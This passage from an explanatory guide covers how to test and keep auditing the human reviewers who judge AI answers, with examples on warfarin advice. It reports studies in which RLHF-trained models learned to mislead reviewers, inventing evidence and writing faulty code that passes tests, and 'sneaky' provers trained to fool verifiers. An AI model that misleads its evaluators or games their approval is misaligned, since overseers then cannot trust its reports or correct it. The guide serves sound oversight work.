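2. **Record an independent verdict.** Ask each reviewer to accept or reject the answer, and to give a reason, before they see any help.
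3. **Show evidence.** Provide quotations, relevant parts of the record or the results of a test, along with the strongest specific objection if a critic has found one. Leave out the AI's verdict and confidence.
4. **Allow a revision.** Let the reviewer change the verdict and record which piece of evidence changed their mind.
5. **Score both verdicts.** Use answer-key items to measure the catch rate and the false rejection rate before and after the evidence.

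Shi and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for a verdict first but didn't test this. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which making an initial decision reduced over-reliance on an AI's advice. An initial verdict isn't enough on its own, since Recchia's first group of participants also gave an initial guess and still finished below the model. Its main value may be that the employer still has the reviewers' original verdicts if the evidence turns out to mislead them.

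Suppose a trial uses 100 bad answers and 100 good ones. Before seeing the evidence, reviewers reject 40 of the bad answers and 10 of the good ones. Afterwards, they reject 30 bad answers and 2 good ones. Their accuracy on the trial falls from 65% to 64%, so the evidence seems to have made no real difference. The table applies these rejection rates to 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time.

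| Verdict used | Bad answers caught | Good answers rejected | Accuracy if each rejection reverses the answer | Accuracy if an infallible doctor checks each rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 40 | 90 | 85.0% | 94.0% |
| After the evidence | 30 | 18 | 91.2% | 93.0% |

If rejecting an answer to a two-option question means switching to the other option, the employer should use the revised verdicts, because they do better than the model and the original verdicts do worse. If rejected answers go to a doctor, the original verdicts catch ten more mistakes than the revised ones, but the doctor has to read 130 answers instead of 48.

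The comparison is fair only if both verdicts come from the same number of people. Shi and colleagues found that their unassisted committees on one dataset had about seven votes per item and the assisted ones about three, because ratings from an earlier project had been included by mistake. Larger committees vote more accurately, so the help looked harmful until the researchers removed the extra votes. Reviewers may also improve simply by looking twice. An employer can check for this by asking for a second verdict on some items without showing any evidence, then subtracting that improvement from the improvement with evidence.

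## Keeping judgements reliable once the work is under way

An employer has to keep checking reviewers after hiring them. A reviewer with a good record may later start pasting answers into a chatbot, become stricter, or notice that agreeing with everyone else pays best. The model under review may also change and start making mistakes that the reviewer has never seen.

### Reviewers who ask a chatbot

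Crowdworkers began using chatbots soon after they became available. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when summarising abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) put the figure at about a third on Prolific. Asking workers not to use AI and showing them the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Both studies used a task that is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so other work may attract less AI use.

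Later estimates of AI use depend heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, admitting only people with approval rates above 98%. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) examined the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants and concluded that about 9% had used AI or got their answers from elsewhere, despite measures to deter them.

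The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly users, with 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted ones. The true share of AI-assisted submissions may be higher, because most of these workers also used other chatbots. Specialist review is also likely to take longer and pay better than other studies, and AI use was more common in longer and better-paid studies.

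Fully automated respondents seem to be rarer still. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues detected them in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere (*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, 2026). Prolific paid for that study and made its detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* quotes the political scientist Sean Westwood, who objects that outside researchers can't test the tool.

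### What happens to a panel

An employer can buy a chatbot's opinion for a few cents, so a human verdict is worth paying for only if people make different mistakes from the chatbot. If three independent reviewers are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right 84.4% of the time. If two of them copy their answers from the same chatbot, the majority vote is always the chatbot's verdict. If that chatbot is also the model under review, it may well approve its own mistakes.

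If all the people Xu and Malkin considered suspect copied their verdicts from the same chatbot, those people would form a majority on about 2% of three-person panels recruited from Prolific and 93% of those recruited from Mechanical Turk.

### Finding out who did the work

Employers usually look for AI use in what people write. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds, and 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Of those 44, 28 mentioned writing style and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. Speed may be a poor clue, though. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of ten minutes over their survey, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference could be due to chance.

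Keystrokes give better evidence of AI use. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted text into their answers at least as many times as there were open questions. They had no independent proof of who had used AI. When they blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, their estimate of AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

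Prolific offers a detector that looks for behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs. In the company's tests, 98.7% of the answers it flagged involved AI, and it wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine answers. A larger share of its flags would be wrong where AI use is rare. If 100 out of 10,000 answers involved AI, then even if the detector caught all 100, it would also flag about 59 genuine ones, and 37% of its flags would be false. A single flag is therefore not a good enough reason for an employer to refuse to pay someone.

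The detector also covers only open-ended questions, so it would miss a reviewer who asks a chatbot whether to accept an answer and then clicks the button. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included a choice, a rating or an exact answer.

Ordinary answer-key items may not expose these reviewers either, since the suspected cheats in Asher and colleagues' study outscored honest participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations. An employer can instead include items that popular chatbots get wrong. If a chatbot is wrong on 20% of two-option items and a reviewer on 25%, both should be wrong on about 5% of items if their mistakes are independent, while a reviewer who copies the chatbot will share its mistakes on all 20%. A large overlap is a good reason to ask the reviewer to explain some recent verdicts on a call, though it isn't proof of copying, because some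 items mislead people and chatbots alike.

Sehgal and colleagues also recommend vetting workers on their record across many studies, because a few workers account for most AI use. Those workers currently risk little by using AI, since researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 from studies whose instructions were known to forbid AI.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

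Reviewers who do their own work still differ in strictness. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Three people scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026, on nine aspects such as response delay and audio quality. A recording's batch explained 1.4% of the variation in overall scores. Batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%, so a recording's score depended much more on who watched it than on how the agent had changed.

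One reviewer joined in May and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's on the same batches. By 10 August, the new reviewer was scoring 43% of recordings, which lowered the average by 0.34 (0.43 × 0.79). The agent had improved by 0.48 since early May, but a manager who read only the unadjusted averages would have seen a rise of just 0.13.

Adding a fixed amount to the newcomer's scores wouldn't fully correct this. The two reviewers disagreed most about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all about events, such as whether the video froze. The newcomer was also more lenient about the worst failures, reporting them 2.2 percentage points less often. The study had too few reviewers to show how large such differences usually are, but it suggests asking about facts where possible, because the answer to "Does the advice mention heart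 valves?" depends less on a reviewer's strictness than the answer to "Is the advice complete?"

Zhang and Esposito could separate the reviewers' effect on scores from the agent's because the first reviewer scored part of every batch and the second scored other recordings from the same batches. They recommend giving part of each batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer the same across all batches. Comparing reviewers this way shows who is stricter, but it can't establish whose scores are correct or detect when all the reviewers gradually become more lenient. The employer therefore also needs to include hidden items with known answers.

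People can also contradict their own earlier judgements, which an employer can check by showing them the same item twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found only 56 reporting such a check. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those judgements were partly about values, and people may be more consistent about facts.

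### A worked audit schedule

Suppose ten reviewers each judge 200 answers a week. The employer could divide each person's week as follows, mixing the items at random.

| Type of item | Number per week | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| New answers that one reviewer judges | 160 | Nothing (ordinary work) |
| New answers that a second reviewer also judges | 20 | Differences in strictness |
| Hidden answer-key items, half of them wrong | 16 | Catch rate and false rejection rate |
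| Answers the reviewer judged at least four weeks ago | 4 | Consistency |

The crew's 2,000 judgements would cover 1,700 new answers, so the audit would take up 15% of their paid work. The employer should change the pairs regularly so that every reviewer overlaps with several others.

Over four weeks, each reviewer would see 32 wrong answer-key items. Someone with a 40% catch rate would catch about 13, so the employer might investigate anyone who catches seven or fewer. A reviewer whose catch rate was still 40% would score that low 2.5% of the time, which means about one false alarm in the crew every four months. A reviewer whose catch rate had dropped to 20% would be flagged 70% of the time.

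The employer will need new answer-key items as reviewers start to recognise the old ones. An expert can find them by checking rejected answers, but this only reveals errors that reviewers have already caught. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees warned that unrepresentative answer-key items keep missing the same problems. The expert should therefore also read a random sample of accepted answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors and reject 5% of its good answers, about 6.6% of accepted answers are wrong. A sample of 50 would then contain about three errors that reviewers missed.

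If one reviewer's results drop, that reviewer may be tired or careless, and a break or feedback may help. If everyone fails on the same items, the instructions may be unclear, or the record may lack information they need. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as the annotators' fault and refused to pay them. Withholding pay is unfair and does not make the instructions any clearer.

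### What different kinds of pay reward

Some ways of paying reviewers encourage them to defer to the model. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and reviewers make independent mistakes. One reviewer accepts everything, while another checks each answer, catching 40% of errors and rejecting 5% of good answers.

| What earns the payment | Items paid: accepts everything | Items paid: checks each answer |
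|---|---|---|
| Any verdict (flat pay) | 100% | 100% |
| Agreeing with a colleague who accepts everything | 100% | 91.5% |
| Agreeing with a colleague who checks | 91.5% | 86.7% |
| Being right on the usual mix of answers | 90% | 89.5% |
| Being right on answer-key items, half of them wrong | 50% | 67.5% |

A flat fee per item favours accepting everything because that takes less time than checking. Hourly pay removes that reason to hurry but doesn't reward care. Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other is worse, since accepting everything earns more even when all the others check honestly. It also costs reviewers money when they catch an error that everyone else missed. Paying for correct verdicts on ordinary work also favours accepting everything if the model is usually right. Careful reviewers earn more only when they are paid for correct verdicts on items with known answers, split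 evenly between correct and incorrect outputs.

That scheme suits an employer who sends rejected answers to an expert. If each rejection instead reverses the model's answer, the balanced bonus would reward this careful reviewer for lowering accuracy. The employer should then pay for correct judgements on the usual mix of answers, which would rightly encourage this reviewer to defer to the model. Paying for correctness requires known answers, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that these don't exist for individual items when reviewers state preferences.

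In experiments, bonuses haven't reliably stopped people from deferring to AI. Recchia's freelancers merely matched the model when offered a bonus, and Jain's raters still relied too much on the AI's verdicts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people earned $3 for each correct verdict on a reading task and $1.50 for each incorrect one, yet they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers. Everyone received the same offer, so the study can't show whether it helped.

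Wen and colleagues also paid people to judge code, and their scheme shows how a bonus can distort stated confidence. A correct verdict given with certainty earned $9, an incorrect one given with certainty earned $1, and "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea could average $5 by guessing and claiming to be certain. The researchers wanted to discourage fifty-fifty answers, and they warned readers not to treat the confidence figures as probabilities. An employer who weights votes by confidence could use a rule that rewards honesty:

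bonus = maximum × (1 − (stated probability − outcome)²)

The reviewer states the probability that the answer is right, and the outcome is 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. If the maximum payment is $4, a reviewer who has no idea whether the answer is right earns $3 by saying 50% but averages only $2 by claiming certainty. A large bonus for correctness may also tempt reviewers to ask a chatbot, so it works best alongside the checks on who did the work.

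### Models trained on reviewers' approval

Developers often train a model on people's ratings, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model learns to predict which answers people will approve, and the first learns to write answers the second scores highly. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training on scores like these barely improved the answers but made the wrong ones more convincing. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for code. After training, the model sometimes invented evidence, and some of its faulty programs passed every simple test people tried.

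In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later identified serious faults in the experiment. In the reading task, the software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted approval didn't receive the stories at all. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen's team replied that the judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either.

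Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three versions of the experiment and didn't rerun the tests with people. They accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead, but their results suggest that Wen's figures overstate the danger when raters and models have the information they need. Nonexperts who rate medical advice without a document to check it against often lack that information, as did the model that never saw the stories. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also gives the general concern some support. It reports that training on feedback raised the share of top-rated answers to more than 80% but made misleading language more common.

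*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training a model on reviewers' approval concentrates its remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. For example, a model might get 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, with 50 obvious errors that reviewers catch 70% of the time and 50 subtle errors that they catch 10% of the time. Training would then remove most of the obvious errors.

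| Per 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 50 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 12 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 20% |

The model's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but the share of the model's errors they catch has halved. They now break even if they wrongly reject 1.3% of correct answers, down from 4.4%, so a crew that used to improve on the model may now make its answers worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may not think to look for.

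### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier for people to check. Kirchner and Chen (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small "verifier" model learned to predict whether a solution was correct. "Helpful" models learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, while "sneaky" ones learned to write wrong solutions that fooled it. As training continued, people working under time limits judged the helpful solutions more accurately but the sneaky ones less accurately. The training therefore helps only if the developer deploys the helpful model and it stays helpful.

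It also made the model less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the earlier method reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They split the work between a solver and a "translator" that rewrites the solver's solution without changing the answer. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after. The translator is meant to argue convincingly for the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so a reviewer would still have to catch the solver's mistakes. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

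Both methods used problems with known answers. To apply them to warfarin advice, a developer would need experts to identify the wrong answers, including those that fail to mention heart valves. Otherwise the model might learn to present the same incomplete advice in clearer steps.

### When a track record expires

A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on the kinds of mistakes the model makes, so a good record with one model may not carry over to the next. An employer should retest reviewers whenever the developer updates the model, the employer changes the model's instructions, or people start asking it different kinds of question. Some updates happen without notice, because a developer can alter a model without renaming it.

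Regular retesting helps with those. The quality of Zhang and Esposito's interview agent changed noticeably even between recorded updates. They estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, uncertainty about its quality was as large as the biggest change they had seen around an update. That figure is imprecise and depends on a few sudden changes in one product, but it makes monthly retesting a reasonable starting point. In their simplest formula, the best interval is proportional to the square root of the audit's cost divided by the rate of drift. An employer whose audits cost four times as much should therefore run them half as often.

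The retest should combine old answer-key items with new errors from the current model. If reviewers still catch 40% of the old errors but only 20% of the new ones, the model's mistakes have probably become harder to spot. If they do worse on both, they have probably become less careful. The old items should be ones the reviewers haven't seen, because they may otherwise remember the answers.

About 50 new errors should usually be enough to show that the share of errors reviewers catch has dropped from 40% to 20%. If the model is right 94% of the time, an expert would have to check about 830 randomly chosen answers to find that many. Until the results are in, the employer should have an expert read more of the answers that reviewers accept, because reviewers may be catching far fewer errors than before.
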